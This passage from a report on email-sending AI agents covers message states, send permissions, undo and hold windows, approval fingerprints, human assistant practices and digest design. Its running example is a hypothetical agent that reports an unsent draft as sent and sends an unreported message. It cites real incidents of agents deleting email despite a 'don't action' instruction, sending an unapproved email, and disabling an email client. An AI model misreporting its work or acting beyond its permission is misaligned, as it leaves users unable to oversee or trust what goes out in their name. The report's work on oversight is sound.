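The agent's report contains the 23 matched messages and the draft. The log contains the same 23 and message 11. Together they contain 25 different messages, but each has 24 entries, so comparing the totals would not reveal the two mistakes.

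The Sent folder would have misled her too. Message 11 left no copy there, so the folder holds only 23 of the agent's messages. If Dana compared it with the agent's list of 24, she would notice one missing, look for it and find the draft. That would seem to explain the difference, and she still wouldn't know that message 11 existed.

Once Dana knows about the draft, she can read it and send it to the customer, who is still waiting for the answer the agent reported sending. For message 11, she has the recipient, the time and perhaps the subject from the log, but not the text. She can look for the text in the tool-call log or ask the recipient to forward the email. She should also find out why the agent didn't report the message. If the agent sent it during a background run, it may have sent others, and she should withdraw its standing permission until she knows.

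The delivery status matters most for message 7, which contained the internal price list and went to the wrong person, Dan Reed. If it had bounced, he would never have received the prices, but the log shows that his mail server accepted it. The agent accurately reported this message, the curt reply in message 15 and the discount in message 19, so all three are in the "sent and reported" group, and Dana will find the problems only by reading the messages.

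Someone with a personal email account may have no administrator's log. The best substitute is to compare the Sent folder with the tool-call log, if the product shows one, and to watch for bounces and unexpected replies. This would miss a message that appears in neither record. A user who can't accept that risk should have the agent save drafts for the user to send, or connect it without permission to send.

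## Drafts, held messages and undo send

How much of a message a user can still correct depends on the state it is in. Dana could still edit all of the agent's reply because it was in her Drafts folder, even though the agent had reported it as sent. She could not have edited it if the agent had sent it while she believed it was a draft.

### The states of a message

An agent's email can pass through six states:

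| State | What has happened | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Someone saved the message but hasn't submitted it | The user or the agent sends it or deletes it |
| Awaiting approval | The assistant has shown the user the message and is waiting | The user allows or refuses it |
| Held | The user or the agent has submitted it, and the system is delaying it | The time runs out, or the user cancels |
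| Sent | The system has released it for delivery | The recipient's mail server accepts or rejects it |
| Delivered | The recipient's mail server has accepted it | Nothing further |
| Bounced | A mail server has reported that it can't deliver it | The user corrects the problem and sends it again |

Most messages skip some of these states. An agent with standing permission can write and submit an email in one step, so Dana has no draft to review. An email to three customers can also be in two states at once if it reaches two of them and bounces for the third.

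A message awaiting approval and a held message may look alike on screen, since both show the text and a button or two. But if Dana goes to lunch without acting on either, the held message goes out and the other stays unsent until she approves it.

### How Gmail and Outlook send a draft

Gmail marks a draft with the label DRAFT. When a program sends the draft, Gmail deletes it and creates a new message labeled SENT, according to Google's *Create and send draft emails*. Gmail returns the new message to the program, which gives the assistant's software good evidence that it sent the email and didn't just save it.

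The new message also has a new identifier, so someone who saved only the draft's identifier can't use it to find the sent email when reconciling records. OpenWork Labs' *Send an existing Gmail draft*, part of the manual for a product that connects agents to mail accounts, describes the same problem.

In Outlook, a program can either create a draft and send it later or do both in one call. Microsoft describes what usually happens when a program uses the single call:

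1. Outlook saves the message in the sender's Drafts folder and returns "202 Accepted".
2. Exchange notifies its transport service, which moves mail between servers.
3. The transport service copies the message.
4. Exchange moves the original from Drafts to Sent Items.
5. The transport service checks the addresses, applies the organization's policies and chooses a route.
6. Exchange delivers the message or passes it to another mail server.
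7. If delivery fails, a mail server sends the user a report.

The program's part ends at step 1, while the message is still in Drafts. An agent that checked the folder at that point could conclude that the send failed and send the email again. OpenWork Labs' *Send an existing Outlook draft after explicit user confirmation* therefore tells developers never to retry automatically after an unclear response, and to check the current state first.

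The order of steps 4 and 5 can also mislead the user. Exchange files the message in Sent Items before it applies the organization's policies, and a policy can still reject the message because of its content. If Dana's administrator had set up a rule against emailing price lists to outsiders, message 7 could appear in her Sent Items even though the rule had blocked it. She would have to look for a rejection notice or check the message trace to find out.

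According to Microsoft, an Outlook message's identifier also changes by default when the message moves to another folder. The draft's identifier may therefore stop working once Exchange has filed the sent copy. A single message can also show conflicting states. In *Graph API returning Draft message instead of Sent Message*, a question on a Microsoft forum, a developer described an email that had already arrived. Microsoft's interface no longer listed it as a draft, but its raw copy was still in a draft state. Software that relied on the raw copy would have told the user that the email hadn't been sent.

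### A standard with a held state

JMAP, an open standard for connecting mail programs to mail servers, has an explicit way to represent a held message. *The JSON Meta Application Protocol (JMAP) for Mail* (Jenkins and Newman, 2019), also known as RFC 8621, keeps the email in one object and the act of sending it in another, called EmailSubmission. That second object has a property named undoStatus, with three possible values:

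- **pending:** the server may still be able to cancel the message.
- **final:** the server has passed the message on to at least one recipient and can't take it back.
- **canceled:** the server will not deliver the message to anyone.

If Dana's mail server supported JMAP and delayed sending, the record for message 19 might include these lines during a hold:

```
"emailId": "message-19",
"sendAt": "2026-10-14T15:30:00Z",
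"undoStatus": "pending"
```

To stop the message, Dana's mail program would ask the server to change the submission's status from "pending" to "canceled". If the request came too late, the server would return an error, so Dana would know the customer was going to get the offer. A server that can't unsend mail sets every submission to "final" from the start. JMAP tracks delivery separately for each recipient, so a "final" message may not have been delivered.

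An assistant could use these properties to build an outbox that shows a release time and a Cancel button beside each pending message. Fastmail, an email company that helped develop JMAP, supports the standard. But agents generally access Gmail and Outlook through Google's and Microsoft's own interfaces, which don't have an equivalent of undoStatus.

### Mistaking a draft for a sent message

If an assistant calls create_draft and Gmail saves the message, the assistant can truthfully write "Done". But a user who asked it to "reply to Alex" will probably think Alex has received the reply. The assistant's software could prevent this by showing the state it got from the provider beside every message, such as "Saved as a draft, not sent". Letting the model describe the state itself is riskier, because agents in Advani's tests often claimed to have done things they hadn't.

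The opposite mistake, sending an email when the user wanted a draft, does more damage. Dana might write "answer the client about the delay" and expect to see a draft, while the model treats this as an instruction to send. Claude's connector has separate functions for drafting and sending, but they take much the same information, and the model chooses between them based on its interpretation of her request. If she has given it standing permission to send, the email goes out before she can correct the misunderstanding.

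Dana can use Outlook's permissions to stop the agent from sending its drafts. Microsoft requires a program to have the Mail.ReadWrite permission to create a draft and the Mail.Send permission to send one. If she grants only Mail.ReadWrite, the agent can write drafts, but Microsoft will refuse to send them for it.

Gmail doesn't separate permission to draft from permission to send as cleanly. Google's sample code for creating a draft requests the gmail.compose permission, which OpenWork Labs lists as enough to send the draft too. A Gmail assistant that "only drafts" may therefore have Google's permission to send, with only its own software preventing it. Before relying on that limit, a user should ask the vendor whether the product has a send function at all.

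A limit that exists only in the conversation is weaker still. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted hundreds of emails, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports. Yue said her inbox was too large for the model to process at once, so the agent compressed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction. Although OpenClaw deleted mail rather than sending it, an agent could lose the instruction "write drafts only" in the same way.

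### The email Instinct sent

In August 2026, an AI assistant called Instinct sent an email that its user hadn't approved. The user, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, was an early tester of Instinct, which Spear Street Technology had developed and offered by invitation only. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table* quotes her public post, in which she wrote that it had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first." She told Instinct that it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email.

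The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* dates the incident to August 21 and lists one press report, from TechCrunch. Spear Street later said it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions.

The case rests on Stanton's own account, which is credible but short and doesn't explain what led to the email. Instinct may have ignored a rule that required her approval, there may have been no such rule, or Instinct may have taken something she said earlier as permission. Each would need a different fix, and there is no way to know which happened without a record of the conversation and the settings.

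Stanton objected that Instinct hadn't asked her before sending the email, though she didn't report any harm from the email itself. She wrote that "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero." Disconnecting the account prevented further emails but couldn't bring back the one Instinct had sent. *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), a blog post about the case by The AI Downside, argues that sending differs from drafting because the user can only write an awkward follow-up after a mistaken send. That is true of any email that goes out immediately, but a hold would give the user some time to cancel, if they knew about it.

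### Approving the exact message

Even when an agent asks for approval, there is a delay between the user's click and the send. If the recipient, text or an attachment changes during that delay, the agent sends a message the user didn't approve. Programmers call this kind of error a "time-of-check to time-of-use" bug.

According to Google, a program can send a Gmail draft as it stands or include new content in the send request, in which case Gmail replaces the draft's message and sends the new version. The draft's identifier stays the same. If an assistant recorded only that Dana had approved "draft 52", the agent could add a 10% discount in the send request, and the record would still show an approved draft.

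Microsoft's function for sending a draft takes the draft's identifier and no new content, so the agent can't change the draft through the send call itself. The agent could still edit the draft between Dana's approval and the send.

A safer design ties the approval to the content. Software can run the whole message through a hash function, which produces a short code, or fingerprint, that in practice changes if even one character does. The steps are:

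1. The software builds the finished message, including the account it will come from, every address in To, Cc and Bcc, the subject, the text and the attached files.
2. It shows all of this to Dana.
3. When she allows the message, the software stores the fingerprint with her approval.
4. Just before sending, it calculates the fingerprint again from the message it is about to submit.
5. If the two match, it sends the message and marks the approval as used. If they differ, it asks her again.

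The software itself has to check whether a message has changed since the user approved it, because a model that changed the message by mistake may also be wrong about whether the change matters. Marking the approval as used keeps one click from authorizing two emails if the program retries.

In Gmail, a developer can get part of this protection without a hash. Gmail gives the message inside a draft its own identifier, which changes whenever a program replaces the message. The software can save that identifier when Dana approves the draft and check that it hasn't changed before sending. It must then send the draft unchanged, with its recipients and attachments, as OpenWork Labs' Gmail function does.

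Suppose Dana approves an email with the price list to her colleague Dan Reeve, and the agent then changes the address to that of Dan Reed, a customer. The fingerprints would differ, and the software would stop the email. But if the screen had shown Reed's address from the start and Dana hadn't noticed, the fingerprints would match and Reed would get the prices. The check guarantees only that Dana had the chance to see what went out.

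The fingerprint also can't cover the contents of a linked document. If the email had linked to an online price list, the fingerprint would include the link, but anyone with access to the list could change the prices after Dana approved the email.

### What undo send does

Undo send works by delaying an email before it goes out. When a user clicks Send in Gmail, Gmail holds the message for a few seconds and shows an Undo button. Clicking it cancels the send and reopens the message as a draft, so nothing has to be retrieved from the recipient's mailbox. Once the time runs out, Gmail sends the email and the button disappears.

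The common mail programs allow only short windows:

| Mail program | Undo window |
|---|---|
| Gmail | 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds |
| Outlook on the web and new Outlook for Windows | Up to 10 seconds |
| Apple Mail | 10, 20 or 30 seconds, or off |

In the older desktop version of Outlook for Windows, a user can create a rule that delays outgoing mail by up to 120 minutes, with exceptions for urgent messages.

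An undo window of a few seconds is enough for someone who clicks Send and immediately remembers the missing attachment. It could also help when Dana approves a message, since she is at the screen when she clicks Allow. But if the agent sends a message under a standing permission, she may not know there is anything to undo.

An email sent through a provider's programming interface doesn't appear to get even these few seconds. Google's *Gmail API . users . drafts* lists functions to create, read, list, update, delete and send drafts, but none to delay or cancel a send. When a program sends a draft, Gmail returns a message already labeled SENT. Microsoft's one-step send function accepts the message and a choice of whether to save a copy, according to Microsoft, but has no setting for an undo window. The undo windows in the table are features of the mail programs, so choosing 30 seconds in Gmail's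 settings shouldn't affect what Claude sends through its connector.

Dana can test this by setting Gmail's undo-send window to 30 seconds and asking the agent to email another of her own addresses. If the message arrives within a few seconds, the undo-send window didn't apply to it. TechRadar's test email from ChatGPT arrived that quickly.

There are two partial exceptions. An agent that clicks Send in browser webmail may get the same delay as a person, but someone would have to be watching to cancel the message. Exchange also lets a program schedule a message for later and keeps it until then. This could serve as a hold, but the assistant's developer would have to build it in and give the user a way to cancel.

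### Recall and deletion

Whether a sent message can be recalled depends on the system that received it. Exchange Online's recall feature tries to remove a delivered email from the recipient's mailbox, but it works only if the sender and recipient belong to the same organization. Microsoft rebuilt the feature in 2023, and by default it can now remove emails the recipient has already read, though an administrator can change this. The sender gets a report on whether the recall worked.

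Dana could therefore use recall to remove the price list from the mailbox of Dan Reeve, who was supposed to have it, but not from that of Dan Reed, who works for a customer. Recall also does nothing about what a person has already read, copied or forwarded.

Chat apps give the sender more control, because one company usually runs the service for both sides:

| Service | Can the sender remove a message? | Main limit |
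|---|---|---|
| Slack | Yes, if the workspace allows it | Colleagues may have read it or seen it in a notification |
| WhatsApp | Yes, for about two days | The chat shows that the sender deleted something |
| Apple's iMessage | Yes, for two minutes | Devices with old software keep the message |
| SMS text message | No | The phone network has no way to take it back |

The last two rows matter for users of ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin, who may not notice which kind of message went out because the Messages app shows both kinds in the same conversation list. On a marketplace, the site's own rules apply. If the site emailed the buyer a copy of the reply, deleting the reply on the site doesn't delete the email.

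An agent also needs a tool for deleting messages, and a connector that can send them doesn't necessarily include one. *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers probed agents for failures, describes an agent that lacked this tool. Faced with a conflict presented as a matter of confidentiality, the agent disabled its whole email client and didn't properly check the result.

Another reason for users to be careful with the word "deleted" is that it may refer only to the sender's copy. If Dana tells the agent to delete the email to Dan Reed, it can move her copy to the trash and accurately report that it has deleted the email. Reed still has the price list, and Dana's record of sending it is now harder to find. She would do better to keep her copy and write to him.

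### How long a hold would have to be

A simple model gives a sense of how long a hold would have to last. Assume that Dana looks at her outbox at random moments, on average once an hour, and that one look tells her nothing about when the next will come. Divide a hold of T hours into a large number of equal slices, n. The chance that she looks during any one slice is about T/n, so the chance that she misses all of them is (1 − T/n)ⁿ. As the slices get smaller, this approaches e^(−T), where e is about 2.718. The chance that she looks at least once before the hold ends is therefore:

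1 − e^(−T)

| Length of the hold | Chance that Dana looks in time |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.3% |
| 30 seconds | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 15% |
| 42 minutes | 50% |
| 2.3 hours | 90% |
| 4.6 hours | 99% |

With Gmail's longest window, Dana would see fewer than one in 100 of the agent's messages before they went out. On a day when the agent sends 18 messages under a standing permission, she would see an average of 0.15 of them in time, or about one a week at that rate. To see half of them in time, she would need a hold of about 42 minutes.

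Some of the model's assumptions overstate the chance of catching a mistake. It assumes that people look at random moments, but they have meetings and they sleep. If the agent writes an email at 11 p.m. and holds it for 2.3 hours, the email leaves at about 1:18 a.m., and the chance that Dana sees it first is close to zero. She may also look at an email without noticing the mistake. If she caught half the errors on the first look and never looked again, every figure in the table would halve.

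But a notice on her phone could make her look much sooner. If she looked every ten minutes on average, a hold of 23 minutes would give the same 90% chance as 2.3 hours does in the table. Prompting her to look therefore helps more than adding half an hour to the hold.

### A hold designed for agents

Holding every message for 2.3 hours would be a poor solution, because each of the 18 recipients would wait that much longer for an answer. A customer who asks in the afternoon whether a part is in stock might buy it elsewhere before the answer arrives.

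Dana could reduce the delay by releasing good messages as soon as she sees them. In the model, the average wait for a hold of T hours is then 1 − e^(−T) hours, or 54 minutes for a 2.3-hour hold. The combined delay falls to about 16 hours, which is still a lot for routine mail, and she would have to keep checking the queue to get it that low.

It makes more sense to vary the hold with the harm a message could do. If the software held only three of the 18 for 2.3 hours and the rest for 30 seconds, the combined delay would be about seven hours even if Dana never released anything early. A set of rules for her business might look like this:

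| Message | Hold | If Dana doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reply to a known contact | 30 seconds | The software sends it |
| First message to a new address | About 2 hours of her working day | The software sends it |
| Attachment to someone outside the company | About 2 hours of her working day | The software returns it to Drafts and reminds her |
| Price, discount, delivery date or acceptance | None: it waits for her approval | It stays unsent, and the software reminds her |

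The lengths are a judgment based on the model, and another business would choose different ones. Under these rules, the software would have held message 7 because of the attached price list and message 19 until Dana approved the discount. The curt reply in message 15 would have gone out after 30 seconds because it was addressed to a known contact and contained no promises.

The last column matters because Dana will sometimes fail to look, even with a two-hour hold. Sending the message anyway makes sense if a late answer would do more harm than a flawed one. It doesn't make sense for a confidential attachment, because she can't get it back. NewCore's gateway also refused by default. Someone who looked once an hour would have about a 5% chance of looking within its three-minute limit, so a limit that short depends on the prompt the gateway sends to the employee's phone.

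For the longer holds, Dana should get a notice as soon as the hold begins. It should show the full address, the text, the attachments and when the message will be sent, with a button to cancel. The software shouldn't send a notice for every 30-second hold, or she will soon dismiss them all by reflex.

The Cancel button has to act directly on the queue of held messages. If it only sent the agent a request to stop, the agent might be busy or misunderstand. Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone and had to run to her computer to shut it down. After Dana presses Cancel, the software should tell her whether it stopped the message or the message had already gone out.

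A correct reply can also become wrong while it waits to be sent, because the customer may write again or the last part in stock may sell. If a new message arrives in the same conversation, the software should stop the countdown and have the agent reconsider its reply. If the text changes, the hold should restart and any approval Dana gave should lapse.

Counting only working hours toward the hold solves the problem of the 11 p.m. email. If Dana's day starts at 8 a.m., a 2.3-hour hold would end at 10:18 the next morning. Until then, the agent should report the email as "held until 10:18", and Dana shouldn't count it as sent.

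## How executive assistants report the letters and email they send

Executives let other people write letters for them long before email. The first chapter of *The Private Secretary* (Kilduff, 1916) begins with an invented steel company president who is leaving town for about five days. He spends a few minutes telling his new secretary how to handle several matters and names the hotel where the secretary can reach him if anything urgent comes up. In the terms this report uses for agents, the secretary has a standing permission and a way to ask.

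Offices developed habits for keeping executives informed of the letters and email their assistants sent. Some of these habits would help Dana with the 24 messages her agent sent, but others work mainly because the assistant is a person.

### Signing for someone else

Canada's Translation Bureau, in its guidance on business letters, gives two ways to sign for a sender who is unavailable and has given permission, both of which show the reader who signed. If John Doe is signing for Frederick Buck, he can sign his own name above "For Frederick Buck", or sign Buck's name and add his own initials, JD, below it.

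British offices often use "p.p.", short for the Latin *per procurationem*, "through the agency of". The law firm Sprintlaw warns that people often misunderstand it, and published advice conflicts on whose name should follow it. Suppose a human assistant, Sam, signs a letter for Dana, and it ends like this:

```
p.p. Dana
Sam
```

*Question 546*, an answer in a banking guide, supports this form, which means Sam signed by Dana's authority. But the legal software vendor top.legal puts "p.p." before the name of the person who physically signs, so a reader used to that version would think Dana had signed for Sam. Plain words such as "Sent for Dana by her AI assistant" avoid this confusion. Whether the message binds Dana is a separate question of agency law.

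In the US Navy, someone who signs for a commander puts "By direction" under their own name. The Department of the Navy's *Correspondence Manual* (2010) set uniform standards for letters across the department, and individual commands add their own controls. At one Navy Reserve command, people need the commander's express written authorization to use the phrase. Its central office reviews, numbers and dates each official letter before anyone signs it, and the signer's department must then return a copy for the command's files.

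Because the office numbers each letter before it is signed, a missing copy leaves a gap in the sequence that someone can investigate. An agent's software could do the same by numbering each message before submitting it to the mail provider. The jump from 10 to 12 might then have alerted Dana to message 11, which the agent sent but didn't report.

Some executives want no indication that an assistant signed for them. In Business Management Daily's *To sign or not sign the boss's name?*, Nan DeMars advises their assistants to type a dated note that authorizes them to sign the boss's correspondence, have the boss sign the note, and keep it on file. She limits this advice to normal correspondence. A similar note for an agent would give the date the user agreed and list the kinds of message the agent may send without asking.

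Email gives an assistant more room to explain who is writing. In an article for the online publication Every, the entrepreneur Nat Eliason says that his assistant, Amanda, could have answered as if she were him. He thought that would be deceptive, so she opens with "Hey this is Amanda responding for Nat", copies in her own address, and continues the conversation from there.

In *The Holy Grail*, the author Tim Ferriss (2008) published a long set of rules for his assistants, and one shows how such an explanation can go wrong. His assistants sign as "Executive Assistant". If he types "dictate" in a reply, they can paste in his words after a stock sentence saying that he is traveling and dictated the answer by phone, which saves them from changing "I" to "he" throughout. But Ferriss had typed the answer, so the recipient might get a false account of how it was written. An agent's email could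 mislead in the same way if the software added the stock line "Dana has approved this message" to all 24.

### The typist's initials

A traditional business letter can also show who typed it. The typist's initials go in lowercase below the signature block, according to the Translation Bureau. If someone other than the signer wrote the letter, the writer's initials can go first in capitals. For example, "AK:md" means that Anya Kurek wrote the letter and Mark Douglas typed it.

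*Letter to Honorable Edmund F. Mansure from Allen W. Dulles* (Dulles, 1955) has more detailed notes. In it, Dulles, then director of the CIA, told the head of another government agency that CIA staff would get copies of that agency's handbook on writing plain letters. The line "WHM:epr (22 June 55)" below his name identifies, by the usual convention, the writer and the typist. The next line shows that someone, apparently in the director's office, rewrote the letter two days later. After that comes a list of the copies and where they went.

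Dulles could have used these notes to find the people to ask about a mistake. Email's Sender field records less, since it doesn't identify the writer.

The initials on a typed letter show who composed and typed it, and the signature shows that someone took responsibility for it. An agent's email carries Dana's name whether or not she read it. To show the same thing as a signature, her copy would need a note of who approved the message or which standing permission covered it. The software should write that note from its own record of her clicks and settings.

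### The reading file

A reading file, or chronological file, holds a copy of every outgoing letter in date order, separate from the subject files. The US National Archives defines reading files as copies of outgoing communications that an office keeps for its staff to review. An executive can read the file to see what the office has sent, including letters that nobody thought worth mentioning.

Secretaries routinely copied the letters they sent. The office handbook *Secretarial practice* recommends keeping a loose copy of every outgoing letter, in carbon if the letter is typed. It also recommends a register that lists the correspondent, the subject, the dates of receipt and reply, and the file's location for each exchange. The Library of Congress' *Reading File*, a surviving example of such copies, contains carbons of letters sent between 1952 and 1978.

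How long an office keeps the file depends on whose file it is. Under the National Archives' rules for its own offices, the agency keeps the file of its head, the Archivist, permanently. Heads of offices keep theirs for three years, and everyone else keeps theirs for six months, or up to two years if they choose. Even six months would usually be long enough for Dana to look up a discount when a customer mentions it on an invoice.

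A reading file is valuable because the assistant doesn't choose what goes into it. An assistant who has misunderstood a client won't know to flag the letter, but the executive may spot the mistake when reading the file. An agent's user can get much the same benefit from a complete list of sent messages with the full text of each. The Sent folder comes close, but some messages may be missing from it.

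Little evidence shows how many mistakes people catch with reading files. Offices kept these files for decades, so people evidently found them useful, but they may have used them mostly to look up old letters. People also read the file only after the letters have been posted, which is too late to stop them.

An agent can also send too many messages for the user to read carefully. If Dana spends 30 seconds on each message, she can read all 24 in 12 minutes. If an agent sent 300 a day, reading them would take her two and a half hours, and she would probably start to skim.

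### Copies, summaries and open items

The simplest way for an assistant to report an email is to copy the executive on it. Ferriss tells his assistants to use Bcc, which hides his private address from the other recipients. He also advises executives who answer a message in an inbox their assistant manages to Bcc the assistant, so that the assistant knows someone has dealt with it. An agent also needs to know when its user has replied to a customer, or it may answer the same message again.

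Many assistants send the executive a summary, because copying the executive on everything would refill the inbox the assistant was supposed to empty. Ferriss wrote that he received more than 1,000 emails a day and that his rules covered 99% of them. For the remaining 1%, his assistant phoned him at 4 p.m. for four to ten minutes. When he was busy or abroad, the assistant left a numbered list on his voicemail, and he replied with a numbered list of answers. He came to prefer voicemail because it made the assistant prepare better and speak more concisely.

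One percent of 1,000 emails is ten, so he spent between 24 seconds and a minute on each. That is enough time to decide if the assistant has already gathered the facts. For a speaking invitation, Ferriss's rules require the assistant to find out the possible dates, the budget and the other speakers before he sees it.

Eliason gets his summary in Slack twice a day. It usually contains two to five emails in total, and he estimates that Amanda handles 95% of his email without him. If something is very urgent, she messages him at once.

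At the software company FlowFuse, an email stays in the chief executive's inbox until someone has completed the action, sent the reply or confirmed the follow-up. The assistant goes through the inbox three times a day and prepares a short summary for their daily conversation. The EA Campus' *20 Do's and Don'ts for Managing an Executive Email Inbox* suggests flagging both emails that need the executive and those the assistant has already handled.

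Paper offices tracked unanswered letters in a suspense file. The National Archives describes how a clerk could file a copy of an outgoing letter under the date a reply was due. If no reply had come by then, the copy served as a reminder to follow up. An agent could track unanswered emails for Dana in the same way, which would help her notice a customer who had stopped replying after a curt email.

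These summaries mainly cover what the executive still has to do. Ferriss's call covered emails that needed his input, and Eliason's Slack message lists those he should answer. Neither man describes a regular report of the routine replies his assistant had already sent. If an assistant gave a customer a wrong answer and thought it was right, the mistake wouldn't normally appear in the summary.

Both men were happy with the results, but neither counted errors. Eliason had worried that people would mind hearing from Amanda, but wrote, "So far it hasn't been an issue." A customer who minded might not have told him. Ferriss warned readers to expect small problems and thought the time saved was worth them. That is a reasonable trade for an author sorting reader mail, but a worse one for a supplier whose routine email contains prices.

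### Graded authority

Executives limit the damage an assistant can do by giving them different authority over different kinds of message. Ferriss's rules for his assistants include these:

| Authority | Ferriss's rule | When he finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Send a stock reply to anyone asking about a product that isn't yet for sale | Normally never |
| Decide, then report | Decide anything under $100 | Afterwards |
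| Ask first | Check with him before booking a talk on a specific date | Before the assistant commits him |
| Don't answer | Label emails from a sender called Expert Click for him, without replying | When he reads them |

Some of his limits are about information. Assistants must never give his private email address to anyone, whatever the message is about.

In another common arrangement, the assistant drafts messages for the executive to sign. FlowFuse handles all of its chief executive's email this way. Several people can read the inbox and write drafts, but only the chief executive sends them. The company's handbook encourages an assistant to draft a reply if they are over 80% certain what the chief executive would say, and asks them to verify every recipient's address. Some AI products work the same way. Fireflies' email assistant, for example, saves its replies as drafts for the user to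 review.

The rules usually develop during the work. When Ferriss sent his assistants an email with "ADD TO RULES" in the subject line, they added its contents to the document. He recommends a two-to-four-week trial for a new assistant and expects things to take up to eight weeks to run smoothly. Eliason recorded himself going through a day's email and explaining each decision. He thought the recording covered more than 85% of the kinds of email he receives. Amanda then asked about anything she was unsure of, and many of her questions led to new rules.

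Eliason also suspects that Amanda has made up other rules he doesn't know about. That may be harmless with an assistant he trusts and can question. If an agent infers a rule from one of Dana's answers, it should show her the rule and let her accept or delete it before acting on it.

### What carries over to an agent

The written parts of these methods suit an agent well because software can number messages, keep copies, record who approved what and apply a list of rules to every message. The parts that depend on the assistant's own judgment are less reliable.

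A good assistant knows the people their employer corresponds with. Kilduff describes how a stenographer gradually learns an employer's customs and policies from the office's daily letters. After a year with Dana, an assistant would be unlikely to confuse Dan Reeve with Dan Reed, and would probably know that the client in message 15 expects a warmer tone. An agent may have access to years of email and still not look up the one exchange that matters. Dana can write some of this knowledge down for the agent. Ferriss had his assistants mark email from anyone at his old university for his attention, and Dana could have the agent do the same with email from her most important clients.

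An assistant is also answerable for mistakes. Their initials are on the letter, and they may have to explain an error to the executive or apologize to the client. They could even lose their job, so they have a reason to check an address twice. When an agent makes a mistake, a log can show that the agent sent the message, but the user is the one who is embarrassed.

The most important difference between a human assistant and an AI agent is that the human often knows when they are unsure. A writer for The EA Campus recalls that when she started as an executive assistant, she wasn't sure how to respond to her executive's emails and spent much of the day deliberating over them. An assistant who notices such doubt can ask, and Amanda's instructions depend on this. An agent may write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one and have no doubt to report, so telling it to ask when unsure is weak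 protection.

FlowFuse's 80% threshold is sensible for drafts because the chief executive reads them before sending. It would be much too low for messages that nobody reads first. If each of the 18 messages Dana's agent sends daily under a standing permission had an 80% chance of being right, an average of 3.6 would be wrong each day. If the errors were independent, the chance of a day without errors would be 0.8¹⁸, or about 2%. For a 90% chance of an error-free day, each message would need about a 99.4% chance of being right.

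Dana should therefore rely on rules that software can check, like those for holding messages, and treat any uncertainty the agent reports as an extra warning. A dollar limit like Ferriss's wouldn't be enough by itself. With a $100 limit, the 10% discount in message 19 would need her approval only if the order was worth $1,000 or more, and the limit wouldn't cover the promise to deliver by Friday, which has no dollar amount.

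## Building a digest of sent messages

Ferriss and Eliason had their assistants summarize the email that still needed a decision. Dana also needs a summary of the email that has already gone out. She could read all 24 messages in 12 minutes, but a good digest would show her which to open first and enough of the others to notice a mistake.

Personal agents already summarize incoming mail. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes having three agents, Muse, Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet, each summarize the key items in his inbox every morning. He turns down the replies they draft, partly because he wants to know "what on Earth it's actually saying to people in my name." People who do let an agent send email also need to know this, but an inbox summary doesn't cover sent messages.

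### From the record to the digest

Software can build the digest in six steps:

1. Start with the reconciled list of sent messages. If the software started with the agent's own report, message 11 would never appear.
2. Group the messages by conversation. A reply's header identifies the earlier messages it answers, and Gmail and Outlook also give each conversation an identifier.
3. Attach the flags. Each flag should give its reason in a few words, such as "internal file sent to a customer".
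4. Order the conversations by consequence, with the most serious first.
5. Write one line for each message.
6. Link each line to the full text, with every address and attachment.

Grouping messages by conversation gives Dana the context for a reply. Suppose message 14 told Colin Ashby, a customer, that his parts were in stock. He answered by asking for a better price, and the agent sent message 19. If Dana sees the two messages together, she can tell that the agent was negotiating. But the software shouldn't show only the latest message in each conversation, because that might be a harmless "You're welcome" sent an hour after a promise.

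The software also has to show which messages it couldn't check. Message 11 left no saved copy, so software that looks for promises may have no text to read. Its line should be marked "not checked", because a line with no flag would look like a message that had passed every check.

The digest software should keep its own copy of each message, because Outlook's identifiers can change and people can edit Slack messages after the agent posts them.

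Each digest should state the period it covers and start where the previous one ended. If an email bounces after Dana has read the digest, the next digest should report the bounce at the top, because she still thinks the customer received the email.

### What each line contains

Each part of the line helps Dana catch a particular kind of mistake:

| Field | Mistake it can expose | Where the software gets it |
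|---|---|---|
| Recipient's full name, organization and address | The agent wrote to Dan Reed instead of Dan Reeve | The To, Cc and Bcc lines, and Dana's contacts |
| Whether the recipient is new to Dana | The agent guessed or mistyped an address | Her own past messages |
| Channel | The agent posted a private answer in a shared Slack channel | The service that sent the message |
| What the message asks or promises, in its own words | The agent offered a discount | The text of the message |
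| Attachments, by file name | The agent attached the wrong file, or forgot the one it mentioned | The message as sent |
| Approved send or standing permission | A permission covers more than Dana intended | The assistant's record of her clicks and settings |
| Whether she can still stop it | She thinks a held message has gone, or that a sent one hasn't | The mail or messaging provider |

The recipient field should never shorten a name. "Dan" could mean Dan Reed or Dan Reeve, and even "Dan Reed" is easy to misread when Dana expects to see "Dan Reeve". If the recipient is a customer, the field should also show the customer's company, which she is more likely to notice.

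"New to Dana" has to mean that Dana has never written to the person herself. If the agent's own messages counted, an address it got wrong on Monday would no longer count as new on Tuesday. The field wouldn't have exposed the mistake in message 7, because Dan Reed is an existing customer, but the attachment's file name would have.

If a standing permission allowed the message, the line should link to that setting so that Dana can narrow it. Muse may already have the information for this link, since SiliconANGLE reports that its Sentinel system checks for an existing policy authorizing whatever leaves the user's virtual machine. If Meta stored that policy with each email, Muse could show users why it sent the email without asking them.

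The last field should give a time where there is one, such as "held until 10:18", because a plain "yes" could be out of date by the time she reads it.

### How a summary hides a discount

Suppose message 19 reads:

```
Hi Colin,

Thanks for your patience. We can take 10% off this order
and have it with you by Friday.

Best,
Dana
```

A language model could describe this email in several ways, all of them accurate:

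| Line in the digest | What else the email could have said |
|---|---|
| Replied to client about pricing | "Our prices haven't changed." |
| Discussed price and delivery with Colin Ashby | "We can't lower the price or deliver before the 30th." |
| Offered Colin Ashby a discount | "We can take 40% off." |
| "We can take 10% off this order and have it with you by Friday." | Nothing that changes the offer |

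The first line gives the email's topic but not what the agent did. Dana's agent probably answers several pricing questions every day, so she would have no reason to open this one. Asking a second model to check the summary for errors wouldn't help, because the summary contains none.

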